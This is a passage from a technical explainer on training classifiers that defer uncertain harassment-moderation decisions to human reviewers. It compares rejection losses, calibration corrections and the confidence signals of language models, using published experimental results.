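The paper's third loss needs far fewer scores, only three for eight categories. The signs of the scores form a three-digit binary code for the category, and the classifier defers if any score is too close to zero. Ordinary consistent classification with a convex loss would need at least seven scores. The paper generalises all three losses to any c up to ½, but none of them gives probabilities, and changing c requires retraining.

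#### Weighted errors

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021) reduces the problem to one that statisticians already understood, in which false alarms and misses carry different penalties. Suppose the penalty is 0.9 for a false alarm and 0.1 for a miss, and p is the probability of harassment. The expected penalty is then 0.9 × (1 − p) for predicting "harassment" and 0.1 × p for predicting its absence, so predicting "harassment" has the lower expected penalty exactly when p exceeds 0.9.

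The method trains one such detector for each class. If exactly one of them gives a positive score, the system predicts that class. If none does, it defers. It also defers if two are positive, which can't happen with perfect detectors (two classes can't both have a probability above 0.9) but does happen with trained ones. For an example with correct label y, the loss is

c · φ(g_y) + (1 − c) · Σ φ(−g_k),

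where g_k is the score for class k, the sum runs over the wrong classes, and φ is a two-class loss.

This method is attractive because it allows many choices of φ. Charoenphakdee and colleagues proved that it is consistent for every φ that works in ordinary two-class classification. One example is the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^z). It can't be used to estimate probabilities, but it never exceeds 1, which limits the harm a mislabelled training message can do.

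Whether the platform gets probabilities depends on φ. The hinge and sigmoid losses don't provide them, and the platform must retrain for each new c. With the logistic loss, repeating the derivation above gives a best score of log(p/(1 − p)) − log((1 − c)/c), which is the ordinary logistic score minus the old threshold. The weighting only moves the cut-off from 2.20 to 0, and the platform can recover the ordinary score by adding 2.20.

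#### An extra class for deferral

Mozannar and Sontag (2020) gave the classifier one more class, "defer". Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention*, show where their loss comes from. If a deferral counts as a prediction that differs from the correct label, the 0-1-c loss equals

[prediction ≠ correct label] + (1 − c) · [prediction ≠ "defer"] − (1 − c),

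where each square bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. A correct decision gives 0 + (1 − c) − (1 − c) = 0, a wrong one gives 1, and a deferral gives c. The last term is constant, so developers can drop it and replace each bracket with a smooth loss such as cross-entropy.

In effect, every training message counts once with its own label and 0.9 times with the label "defer". The total loss is lowest when the output is p/1.9 for each ordinary class, where p is the true probability of that class, and 0.9/1.9 = 0.474 for "defer". If a message's most likely class has probability 0.83, its output is 0.437, which is below 0.474, so the system defers. At 0.96 the output is 0.505, so the system decides. Multiplying the class outputs by 1.9 recovers the true probabilities, so in theory this loss also yields probabilities, and a new c needs no retraining. At the exact minimum,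 the "defer" output is the same for every message and so carries no information. Any advantage over plain cross-entropy must therefore come from how real networks fall short of that minimum.

### Training a separate rejector

The methods so far use the classifier's own scores to decide when to defer. In 2016, Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri proposed training the classifier together with a rejector, a separate function that determines when to defer. They argued that a confidence threshold is generally suboptimal unless the classifier is already the best possible one.

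An example in Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention*, translates easily to messages. Suppose a model sees only a message's length and how hostile its words are. For short messages, the correct label is a coin toss whatever the words. For long ones, hostility settles it. The ideal system defers every short message and decides every long one. A linear classifier based on hostility is most confident about messages far from its cut-off, so a threshold on its confidence defers long messages of middling hostility and decides short, very hostile ones. A second linear function based on length fixes this immediately. (The paper uses the example against the extra-class method, which also fails here if its scores are linear.)

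A flexible network could learn to output 0.5 for every short message, and a confidence threshold would then be enough to reject those messages. The argument for a separate rejector is therefore strongest when the classifier is too simple for its task.

With exponential losses, the combined loss has the form

A · e^(αr) + c · e^(−βr).

Here A is the classifier's loss on the message, r is the rejector's score (the system decides the message itself if r is positive), and α and β are positive constants that the developer chooses. The first term penalizes deciding messages on which the classifier does badly, and the second penalizes deferring. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best r is positive exactly when the average of A is below c · β/α. The method follows Chow's rule if this condition is equivalent to the error probability being below c.

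With two classes, the deferral boundary can be put in exactly the right place. The lowest average exponential loss is 2√(p(1 − p)), which is 0.60 at p = 0.90. When the review cost c is 0.10, a ratio β/α of 6 puts the boundary at p = 0.90. The rejector's score shows only which side of the boundary a message is on, and the developer must retrain both the classifier and the rejector when c changes. *RISAN* (Kalra, Shah and Manwani, 2021) presents a deep two-class version with a smooth, sigmoid-shaped loss that also includes the review cost. The width of its deferral region can vary from input to input.

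#### Why it breaks with three classes

Ni and colleagues found that this construction fails with more than two classes. The lowest average of the exponential loss they studied depends on all the probabilities, whereas Chow's rule depends only on the largest. Suppose the platform sorts messages into harassment, spam and harmless:

| True probabilities | Lowest exponential loss | Ratio β/α that puts the boundary here |
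|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.10, 0 | 0.60 | 6 |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.95 | 9.5 |

Both messages sit exactly at Chow's threshold, so the boundary has to run through both, but no single ratio can do that. In general, for K classes, the two extreme cases require

β/α = 2√((1 − c)/c) and β/α = (K − 2) + 2√((K − 1)(1 − c)/c).

The formulas agree when K = 2. At K = 10 and c = 0.10 they give 6 and 26.

Either ratio leads to expensive mistakes. With a ratio of 9.5, the system automatically decides a message that is 66% likely to be harassment and 34% likely to be spam, even though the expected error cost is $6.80 and a review costs $2. With a ratio of 6, it sends a message with class probabilities of 0.95, 0.025 and 0.025 for a $2 review, even though the expected error cost is $1. Ni and colleagues proved that the logistic loss fails in a similar way. They left open whether any consistent loss of this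 kind exists for more than two classes.

#### Losses that repair it

Mao and colleagues found that some do. They showed that the lowest average of the classifier's loss must depend only on the largest probability, and they found three losses that meet this condition. The simplest is the mean absolute error, which is 1 minus the softmax output for the correct class. If the outputs are s₁, s₂ and s₃, its average is 1 − (p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃). Giving the most likely class an output of 1 minimizes this average, which then equals 1 minus the largest p. Both messages in the table therefore have a lowest average loss of 0.10, and a ratio of 1 works for every message.

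But the repair means the classifier's outputs can no longer be used as probabilities. The best output is 1 for the most likely class whether its true probability is 0.99 or 0.55, so the classifier appears certain about everything and only the rejector's output reflects any uncertainty. The paper also acknowledges that all three losses may be hard to optimise. Networks train poorly on the mean absolute error, the second loss (a constrained hinge) doesn't fit the usual softmax output, and the third (a margin loss) isn't convex.

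Their more practical proposal has two stages. Developers first train an ordinary classifier with cross-entropy, or take one that already exists, and freeze it. They then train only the rejector, using the loss

[classifier is wrong] · Φ(−r) + c · Φ(r),

where Φ can be the exponential function e^(−t). If the classifier is wrong with probability q on messages of a certain kind, the average is q · e^r + c · e^(−r), which is smallest at r = ½ log(c/q). This is positive when q is less than c, as Chow's rule requires, for any number of classes.

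Solving for q, the probability that the classifier is wrong, gives q = c · e^(−2r). The two-stage method therefore amounts to training a second model, the rejector, to estimate how likely the classifier is to be wrong. If c changes, the platform can in principle move the cut-off on r. If it prefers to retrain, it only has to retrain the rejector.

| Method | Exact minimiser gives probabilities? | When c changes |
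|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy or logistic loss with a threshold | yes | move the threshold |
| Double hinge and multiclass hinge losses | no | retrain |
| Weighted errors with hinge or sigmoid loss | no | retrain |
| Weighted errors with logistic loss | yes | shift the scores |
| Extra "defer" class with cross-entropy | yes, after rescaling | rescale and move the threshold |
| Classifier and rejector trained together | not in general | retrain both |
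| Two stages with exponential loss | yes, of an error | move the cut-off or retrain the rejector |

### How the losses compare in experiments

Published comparisons disagree about how well plain cross-entropy works. Ni and colleagues' results favour it. They first tested it on artificial data with eight classes, for which they could calculate the best possible result, and cross-entropy came closest to that result at every review cost. They also trained a rejector jointly with the classifier, once for each of the two conflicting ratios, and saw the two failures the theory predicts. At c = 0.2, with 10,000 training examples per class, one version deferred nothing and the other deferred 23% of cases, while cross-entropy deferred 28%.

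They then used five public data sets with between 4 and 26 classes, small networks with one hidden layer, and review costs (c) from 0.05 to 0.4. Cross-entropy matched or beat the other methods on all five data sets. The hardest test was *yeast*, with ten classes and only 1,000 training examples. Both jointly trained rejectors deferred every *yeast* case, even at c = 0.4. Cross-entropy also deferred every case at c = 0.05, but at c = 0.2 it classified some cases and got 80.6% of them right.

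Cross-entropy was the best method in their comparison, but it was badly overconfident on one data set. At c = 0.05, a system should decide only cases that it has at least a 95% chance of getting right, so its accuracy on the decided cases should be at least 95%. Cross-entropy's accuracy was 99.8% on *letter* and 98.3% on *satimage*, but 82.0% on *covtype*, which has seven classes. An 18% error rate gives an average loss of 0.18 per decided case, compared with 0.05 for a review, so reviewing every *covtype* case would have given a lower loss.

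Charoenphakdee and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. They trained multilayer and convolutional networks on two sets of sensor readings and three sets of small images, with review costs from 0.1 to 0.4. Cross-entropy had almost the same 0-1-c loss at every review cost, because the networks' confidences on ambiguous cases were too high to trigger review. The researchers had already applied a standard correction to these confidences after training, using extra data they provided for this method. When they flipped 25% of the training labels at random, the weighted-error method with the sigmoid loss did best in most cases.

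Mao and colleagues compared newer methods on larger image networks. Their score is the average 0-1-c loss in percent, and lower is better:

| Data set | c | Extra class, logistic | Extra class, generalised cross-entropy | Rejector trained jointly | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.03 | 1.61 | 2.16 | 2.22 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 0.05 | 4.48 | 3.62 | 3.64 | 3.31 |
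| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.15 | 10.40 | 14.99 | 14.99 | 9.23 |

(The review costs come from Mao and colleagues' paper on the extra-class method, which has identical figures for the first two methods.)

A system that defers every image has a loss of exactly c, which was 15% on CIFAR-100. Two of the four methods scored 14.99% on that data set, so their training achieved practically nothing. The paper accurately describes the jointly trained rejector's results as comparable to those of earlier methods, but on CIFAR-100 the earlier method it matches had also failed. The two-stage method did best on all three data sets, and its loss on CIFAR-100 was 38% lower than that of deferring everything.

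Neither paper makes the most useful comparison, between the two-stage method and a simple threshold on the same frozen classifier's softmax output. Both rely on earlier experiments by Cao and colleagues (2022), in which thresholding did worse than the extra-class losses. The two-stage method's lead could therefore come from its rejector, the cross-entropy training of its first stage, or both.

The conflicting results on cross-entropy probably reflect differences in the networks. Ni and colleagues used small networks on tables of numbers and got usable probabilities on most of the data sets. Charoenphakdee and colleagues used more complex networks, mostly on images, and found overconfidence that made the thresholds fail. Both results fit the theory, since a threshold on a proper loss works only when the trained network comes close to the true probabilities.

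### One review cost or all of them

A loss with a fixed c requires less information from the model than a proper loss does. At c = 0.10, any model that puts each message on the correct side of 0.90 minimises the 0-1-c loss. A model could output 0.99 for every message above the threshold and 0.60 for every message below it, and the platform's costs would be as low as possible. If the review price then rose to $4, the threshold would drop to 0.80, and a message with a true probability of 0.83 should no longer go to a person. The system would still defer it, because the model gives it 0.60. This model would not minimise a proper loss, because only the true probabilities do.

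A short calculation connects the two kinds of loss. Suppose the platform doesn't know its review cost c and considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. If the classifier gives a case confidence p, the system defers the case when p is below 1 − c, or equivalently when c is below 1 − p.

If the prediction is correct, the loss is c when the system defers and 0 when it decides. The average over all c is

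∫ c dc from 0 to 1 − p = (1 − p)²/2.

If the prediction is wrong, the loss is c when the system defers and 1 when it decides. It decides for a share p of the possible costs, so the average is

(1 − p)²/2 + p = (1 + p²)/2.

Now let z be 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Both results fit a single formula:

average 0-1-c loss = ½(p − z)² + ½(1 − z).

The first term is half the squared error of the confidence. The second is half the error indicator and doesn't depend on p. It appears because even deferring a wrong prediction, which is the best way to handle it, incurs a loss of c, and c averages ½.

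If a fraction a of the predictions with confidence p are correct, the first term averages ½(p − a)² + ½a(1 − a). This is smallest when p = a, meaning the confidence is calibrated. Miscalibration therefore adds ½(p − a)² to the loss, averaged over all review costs.

The overconfident classifier from the first section shows where this extra cost arises. It reports a confidence of 0.95 for messages on which it is right 85% of the time. With errors at $20, deciding one of these messages has a true expected cost of $3, but the system acts as if it were $1. It correctly defers when a review costs less than $1 and correctly decides when a review costs more than $3. Between $1 and $3, it decides messages it should defer, wasting the difference between $3 and the price of a review. At $2, it wastes $1 a message. Averaged over all prices from $0 to $20, the waste is $0.10 a message, which is ½ × 0.10²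 × $20.

Miscalibration can therefore do harm at some review costs and not at others. A platform with a fixed review cost only needs its confidence scores to fall on the right side of one threshold, but if the cost varies, the scores need to be accurate over the whole range of costs the platform may face.

The logistic loss can be derived in the same way, but with unequal weights on c. If waste is measured against the best action in hindsight, deferring a correct prediction wastes c and deciding a wrong one wastes 1 − c. Weighting the waste at each c by 1/(c(1 − c)) and integrating over c gives the logistic loss, which is −log p for a correct prediction and −log(1 − p) for a wrong one. The weight is 4 at c = 0.5, about 11 at c = 0.10 and about 101 at c = 0.01. Compared with squared error, logistic training therefore puts much more emphasis on thresholds near 0.99, where a review counts for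 about a hundredth of an error.

For the messaging platform, these results favour cross-entropy with a threshold, provided someone checks the confidences afterwards. The right trade-off between moderators' time and classifier errors changes with the queue, and retraining a classifier each time moderators fall behind is impractical. If the platform has bought a large model that it can't retrain, a second-stage rejector is a reasonable alternative. Losses that give no probabilities make more sense where the trade-off is fixed and many training labels are wrong, as in the experiments with flipped labels.

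## Checking and correcting the confidence

A review threshold of 0.90 saves money only if the classifier's accuracy rises above 90% at the same point as its confidence. Suppose the classifier is right about 84% of the messages to which it assigns a confidence between 0.90 and 0.94. Deciding one automatically costs 0.16 × $20 = $3.20 on average, which is $1.20 more than the $2 cost of a review. Confidence that is too low also wastes money. If the classifier is right about 95% of messages with a confidence of 0.86, the platform pays $2 to review each one when deciding it automatically would cost $1 on average.

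### A small average error can be an expensive one

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, people sort labelled cases into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of cases in bin b and n is the total. Yang and Bi work through an example with 100 patients in five bins of predicted cancer risk. The largest gap, 15 points, is in a bin of 10 patients and adds 0.015 to the total. A gap of only 5 points in a bin of 45 patients adds more, 0.0225. The ECE is 0.0675.

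Because of this weighting, the ECE can be tiny while the confidence is badly wrong at the threshold. The table compares two imaginary classifiers that have the same confidences on 10,000 messages but different accuracies.

| Confidence | Messages | Average confidence | Accuracy of classifier A | Accuracy of classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.70 | 1,500 | 0.60 | 60% | 50% |
| 0.70–0.90 | 2,500 | 0.80 | 80% | 70% |
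| 0.90–0.94 | 1,000 | 0.92 | 84% | 92% |
| 0.94–1.00 | 5,000 | 0.98 | 98% | 98% |
| **ECE** | | | 0.008 | 0.040 |
| **Daily loss from miscalibration** | | | $1,200 | $0 |

Classifier A is perfectly calibrated except in the one bin where calibration matters. Classifier B has five times A's ECE, but its confidence is wrong only on messages that people review anyway.

Wide bins can also hide a gap at the threshold. With ten equal bins, a common choice, all 6,000 messages above 0.90 share a bin. Classifier A's average confidence there is 97% and its accuracy is 95.7%, so the bin shows a gap of only 1.3 points, although the gap at the threshold is 8 points. Real networks' predictions cluster in that bin. In an experiment in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022), a network classifying the small photographs of CIFAR-10 gave nearly 92% of test images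 a confidence of at least 0.9. A platform should therefore use narrow bins around 1 − c and check the gap there, whatever the overall ECE.

### Confidence calibration and top-label calibration

Even a narrow bin can be misleading if it mixes messages with different predicted labels. Suppose 1,000 messages have a confidence of 0.92. The classifier predicts "harassment" for 250 of them and is right about 200 (80%). It predicts "not harassment" for the other 750 and is right about 720 (96%). Overall it is right about 920 of the 1,000, which matches the confidence. But each automatic removal costs 0.20 × $20 = $4 on average, twice the price of a review, so removing the 250 messages automatically costs the platform $500 more than reviewing them.

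Let c(X) be the predicted class for input X (not to be confused with the review cost), h(X) the confidence and Y the correct label. The classifier in this example has confidence calibration, the usual kind from the first section:

P(Y = c(X) | h(X)) = h(X).

Gupta and Ramdas propose a stricter requirement, top-label calibration:

P(Y = c(X) | h(X), c(X)) = h(X).

Now 92% of the "harassment" predictions at 0.92 must be right, and so must 92% of the "not harassment" predictions.

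The paper's argument for the stricter version is that people always receive a confidence together with a label. A patient who hears that she has a certain disease with probability 0.6 wants to know what fraction of people given that diagnosis and probability have the disease. Confidence calibration gives her the accuracy over everyone with a score of 0.6, whatever their diagnosis. In the paper's two-class example, every prediction has a confidence of 0.6, but predictions of one class are right 20% of the time and predictions of the other are always right. The ordinary ECE is 0, whereas calculating the gaps separately for each predicted class gives an error of 0.4.

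With only two classes, top-label calibration is the same as calibrating the probability of harassment. Messages with harassment probabilities of 0.92 and 0.08 both have a top-label confidence of 0.92, but their predicted classes differ. Checking the two probabilities separately therefore checks each predicted class separately, which developers fail to do if they pool the two ends of the scale.

Gupta and Ramdas found a milder form of the problem in their CIFAR-10 network, a ResNet-50. Among predictions with a confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, average confidence and accuracy were almost equal, at about 0.545. But within that range, the network was right about 20% of the time when it predicted one class and about 90% of the time when it predicted another. Between 0.9 and 1.0, the overall gap between confidence and accuracy was about 1 point, but it was about 5 points for a class that made up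 roughly 8% of test images. Across four networks, the per-class error was often two to three times the ordinary ECE.

Some of that difference is probably noise. Splitting a test set by class leaves fewer images in each group, and random gaps in small groups add to the error because the formula ignores their sign. The 5-point gap is more convincing because it comes from a group of several hundred images and falls where a review threshold would usually be.

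### Correcting each predicted class separately

Gupta and Ramdas's remedy is histogram binning, an older method that replaces each confidence with the accuracy people have measured for similar cases. They apply it separately to each predicted class. For the messaging platform it would work like this:

1. Reviewers label some messages that the developers didn't use for training, say 6,000.
2. The developers split them by predicted label, giving perhaps 1,200 "harassment" and 4,800 "not harassment" predictions, and mark each prediction right or wrong.
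3. They sort each group by confidence and cut it into bins of about k messages. With k = 100, that makes 12 bins for "harassment" and 48 for "not harassment".
4. They compute the share of right predictions in each bin.
5. When a new message arrives, the system finds the bin for its predicted label and confidence and reports that bin's share as the new confidence.

If 80 of the 100 "harassment" predictions with confidences from 0.91 to 0.93 were right, new "harassment" predictions in that range get a confidence of 0.80 and go to review. The predicted label never changes, so the classifier's accuracy stays the same.

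For any distribution of messages, the method's expected per-class calibration error is at most about √(1/(2k)), where k is the number of cases per bin, as long as new messages come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Gupta and Ramdas recommend between 50 and 150 cases per bin, which gives a bound of 0.10 at k = 50 and 0.058 at k = 150. Lowering the bound to 0.02 would take 1,250 cases per bin, although the typical error is smaller than the bound.

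In their experiments, the method helped when each class had enough data. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the ResNet-50's average per-class error slightly, from 0.025 to 0.020, and its largest error in any bin much more, from 0.315 to 0.107. Temperature scaling, the most common correction, left the largest error at 0.305. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, per-class binning made the average error worse for all four networks (from 0.118 to 0.143 for the ResNet-50). The researchers suspect that some classes were too rare. This is plausible because 5,000 calibration images spread over 100 classes and 15 bins leave about three images per bin.

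Fixing the number of cases per bin instead of the number of bins avoids this. Gupta and Ramdas tested it on records of forest cover in which the most common of seven classes was about 100 times as frequent as the rarest. With k = 100, the rarest class had only 183 calibration cases, so the method gave it a single bin. After correction, the error was fairly even across classes. The classifier, a random forest, had been underconfident, whereas the small networks that Ni and colleagues trained with cross-entropy on forest-cover data were overconfident. Developers therefore can't assume that a classifier is overconfident just because most networks are.

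### Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Binning discards the differences between messages in the same bin. Other corrections fit a curve that maps the old confidence to a new one, which uses the data more efficiently if the curve has the right shape.

Temperature scaling divides the raw scores by a number T before the softmax. With two classes, this divides the log-odds f = log(p/(1 − p)) by T. If T = 2, "See you at practice tonight" drops from f = 3.18 to 1.59 and from a confidence of 0.96 to 0.83, so it now goes to a person. To reach 0.90 after the correction, a message needs a raw confidence of 0.988. *Private Federated Multiclass Post-Hoc Calibration* (Maddock, Cormode and Maple, 2025) traces the method to a 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues, who found that common networks could be extremely over- or underconfident and that scaling by this one number greatly reduced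 the error.

Temperature scaling applies the same T to every message, so it doesn't change the predicted labels. With two classes, it doesn't change the order of the confidences either, which matters for the tests in the next section. It also can't fix the example in which, at a confidence of 0.92, "harassment" predictions were right 80% of the time and "not harassment" predictions 96%, because it gives both the same new confidence.

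Platt scaling can correct this miscalibration. It learns a slope A and an offset B, and replaces the log-odds of harassment, f, with A · f + B. The two kinds of message have log-odds of 2.44 and −2.44. Their true probabilities of harassment are 0.80 and 0.04, or 1.39 and −3.18 in log-odds. Solving the two equations gives A = 0.93 and B = −0.90. The offset corrects the classifier's bias towards "harassment". The slope is nearly 1, so the classifier was not overconfident in general. The correction also changes the predicted label of messages whose predicted probability of harassment was just over 0.5.

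Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy doesn't fall as the score rises. It fits the non-decreasing function with the smallest squared error on the labelled cases. The result is a step function. If 88% of predictions at 0.91 were right but only 86% of an equal number at 0.92, the method merges the two groups and gives both 0.87. It can correct a bend in the calibration curve that temperature and Platt scaling would miss, but it can also add steps that reflect only chance variation in the labelled cases.

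| Method | What it learns | Labelled cases it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | one number | hundreds, spread over the usual traffic |
| Platt scaling | two numbers | hundreds, with enough of both predicted labels |
| Isotonic regression | a rising staircase | enough for every step, especially the one at the threshold |
| Per-class histogram binning | one accuracy per bin and class | 50–150 per bin |

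The figures for the scaling methods are rough. These methods estimate only one or two numbers from all the labelled cases, so they need fewer cases than binning, which estimates each bin's value from the cases in that bin alone. Their drawback is that the bulk of the data determines the fit. If most messages have a confidence of 0.98, the best temperature is the one that suits those messages, and a confidence of 0.90 may still be wrong after scaling.

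More flexible methods can make predictions worse when labels are few or unrepresentative. Maddock and colleagues tried a version of per-class binning on many devices, each using its own data, which came mostly from a few classes. The corrections fitted the local data well but reduced accuracy on the data as a whole. Unlike Gupta and Ramdas's version, theirs rescales the new probabilities to add up to 1 and can change the predicted label.

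### How many labels the threshold needs

The platform has to check whichever correction it chooses on labels it didn't use for the fit. Binning matches its own calibration data by construction, so a test on the same messages would always give a calibration error of zero.

If a share a of n labelled predictions is correct, the standard error of that share is √(a(1 − a)/n). With 500 cases and 90% accuracy, this is √(0.9 × 0.1/500) = 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points, so the true accuracy is probably within about 2.6 points of the measured 90%.

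| Labelled cases near the threshold | Standard error at 90% accuracy | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.2 points | 82–98% |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 84–96% |
| 500 | 1.3 points | 87–93% |
| 2,000 | 0.7 points | 89–91% |

The platform couldn't distinguish classifier A's 84% from the required 90% with 50 labels, but it could with 500. Distinguishing 89% from 90% would take thousands of labels, but an error of 1 point costs only $0.20 a message.

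The 500 cases must come from near the threshold. In the earlier table, only a tenth of messages have a confidence between 0.90 and 0.94, so a random sample of all traffic would need 5,000 labels to include 500 of them. At $2 a label, that costs $10,000. Labeling 500 messages drawn only from that range costs $1,000, which is less than classifier A loses in a day.

The review queue produces labels every day, but only for messages with confidence below 0.90, and the harmful mistakes are just above that threshold. A platform that recalibrates only on reviewed messages has to guess how the calibration curve continues above 0.90.

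### When the training data had different class frequencies

Developers often rebalance training data so that a rare class contributes enough examples. The resulting probabilities then fit the rebalanced data rather than the real traffic, but Bayes' rule gives an exact correction.

Consider a second model that predicts whether the classifier is right about a message, like the separately trained rejector in the previous section. Vasilyev, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Conditional Risk*, study the general problem of predicting a classifier's loss on each input, and show that it can be treated as an ordinary regression on past losses. Suppose the classifier is right about 85% of messages, but the developers train the second model on equal numbers of right and wrong predictions. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the classifier is right about a message x are

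P(right | x) / P(wrong | x) = [P(x | right) / P(x | wrong)] × [P(right) / P(wrong)].

Rebalancing doesn't change the likelihood ratio, but it sets the prior odds to 1. In real traffic the prior odds are 0.85/0.15, or about 5.67. If the model gives a score s, the real odds are therefore 5.67 × s/(1 − s).

| Score from balanced training | Odds | Odds × 5.67 | Real probability of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
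| 0.30 | 0.43 | 2.4 | 0.71 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 5.7 | 0.85 |
| 0.61 | 1.56 | 8.9 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 4.00 | 22.7 | 0.96 |
| 0.90 | 9.00 | 51.0 | 0.98 |

A message with a score of 0.50 gives no evidence in either direction, so the classifier's chance of being right is its average accuracy, 0.85. The correct cut-off on the score is 0.61. A platform that compares the raw score with 0.90 instead pays $2 to review each message scored 0.80, when letting the classifier decide would cost about $0.85 on average.

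The same thing happens, in the more dangerous direction, when developers balance the harassment classifier's own training data. If 12% of real messages are harassment and half the training messages were, the factor is 0.12/0.88, or 0.136. A message that scores 0.90 for harassment has real odds of 9 × 0.136 = 1.23, or a probability of 0.55. Removing it automatically costs $9 on average. The score must reach 0.985 for the real probability to be 0.90. A score of 0.10 means a real probability of 0.015, so the classifier is underconfident when it predicts "not harassment".

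The correction adds a constant to the log-odds, log 5.67 = 1.73 in the first example and log 0.136 = −1.99 in the second. It is therefore Platt scaling with the slope fixed at 1, and the only labels it requires are those used to estimate the real class frequencies. It assumes that the training examples of each class resemble the real ones. If the developers discarded mainly obvious harmless messages, the first factor changed too, and they need a correction fitted to real traffic.

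### Language models as classifiers

A platform can also give a large language model its harassment rule and ask it to choose between (A) "harassment" and (B) "not harassment". There are three common ways to get a confidence out of it:

- **Token probability.** Before the model writes its answer, it computes a probability for every possible next token, or piece of text. Dividing the probability of "A" by the sum for "A" and "B" gives a probability of harassment.
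- **Stated confidence.** The prompt asks the model to write down how sure it is, for example as a number from 0 to 100.
- **Agreement between samples.** The platform runs the same message several times with some randomness and counts how often the model gives the same answer.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model's token probabilities and its stated confidence are not interchangeable, since either can be well calibrated when the other is not. In practice, the choice may depend on which of the two the supplier makes available. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, tested 19 language models through commercial interfaces and got usable token probabilities from none of them.

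#### Comparing the three signals

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared the signals on content moderation, using six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks. Half of the items were harmful. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than token probability for every model (0.189 against 0.368 for Llama-3.1-8B, for example, and 0.040 against 0.127 for OLMo-2-7B). But token probability was better at ranking likely errors lowest, again for all six models. Agreement among five samples did this less well.

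Token probability looks like the better choice where it is available, because miscalibration is the easier fault to fix. Hu fitted one temperature per model on half the items, about 700, and on the other half the ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Even a 2.8-fold reduction would bring the ECE of token probability below that of uncorrected stated confidence for five of the six models.

The fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, so the raw probabilities are a poor measure of confidence. A calibrated probability of 0.90 corresponds to a raw token probability of 0.997 at a temperature of 2.7, and to one above 0.99999999 at 9.0. A platform that applied its 0.90 threshold to the raw output would handle nearly every message automatically.

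Because half of Hu's items were harmful, the temperatures don't carry over to a platform where 12% of messages are harassment. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items and missed 8% of harmful ones, so 52% of its flags were right on the balanced test. At the same error rates, only about 13% would be right on the platform. As in the earlier example, a temperature can't correct this lean toward flagging, so the platform also needs at least an offset. The lean can also depend on the prompt. When Hu swapped the letters of the two options, the direction of the errors reversed in 4 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

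Confidence measured by agreement can also take only a few values. With five samples and two labels, the majority must be 3, 4 or 5, so the confidence can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0. A threshold of 0.90 therefore requires all five samples to agree, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will still pass.

Earlier studies ranked the three signals differently. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists three such studies. One from 2023 favours stated confidence over probabilities estimated by sampling. Of the two from 2024, one favours token probability for less common questions and the other favours agreement over stated confidence. The paper also shows that the ranking can change with the method of measurement even when the answers are the same. Hu's results suggest one reason, since the signal that did best on calibration did not do best on ordering.

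#### Stated confidence in current models

Hu's models were small and already dated when tested. Ibrahim and Zaki tested current models on 15 social science tasks, such as detecting persuasion, politeness and misinformation, and had each model give its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. They also tested Jev, a commercial "decision model" that returns a probability for each label and writes no text. The table gives the median across the tasks.

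| Model | ECE | Accuracy at a confidence of 0.9 or more | Share of items at 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.066 | 86% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.073 | 95% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.075 | 94% | 10% |
| Jev | 0.157 | 82% | 38% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.192 | 90% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.233 | 74% | 71% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.233 | 74% | 76% |

The older finding that language models can't state a trustworthy confidence no longer holds for all of them. But the ECE is a poor guide to which model suits a threshold of 0.90. Opus 5 has the lowest ECE, but its most confident answers are less than 90% accurate, while Kimi K2.6's reach 90% with an ECE three times as high. GPT-5.6 Sol would decide three-quarters of the items and get about 26% of those wrong. At the platform's prices, each decision would cost $5.20, and the platform would do better to review them all. These accuracies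 are averages over all answers with confidence above 0.9, so accuracy just above the threshold may well be lower.

The medians don't show the large differences between tasks. In an empathy task, Jev gave 78% of items a confidence of at least 0.9 and got 62% of those wrong. In a task on predicting toxicity, it got 39% of its confident answers wrong. Calibration was best on a dialect of Indian English, where the researchers had expected it to be worst. They recommend collecting a small set of human labels for each concept before relying on a threshold.

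Results for the same model on different tests support that advice. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, about a third of what Ibrahim and Zaki measured. Ibrahim and Zaki ran the model with little reasoning, which may explain part of the gap, but their tasks also have disputed answers, and they counted a single official label as correct. On *ConfidenceBench*, ECE fell between generations, from 0.198 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 0.141 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6. One human tester scored 0.053.

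Results for hate speech, the subject closest to the messaging example, vary just as much. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) found that 84% of a MiniMax model's errors had a stated confidence of 0.9 or more, so a threshold of 0.90 would send at most 16% of its errors to a person. The tested models also missed more abuse aimed at women than abuse aimed at other groups. Their confidence on errors was no lower for abuse aimed at women, so moving the threshold wouldn't close the gap.

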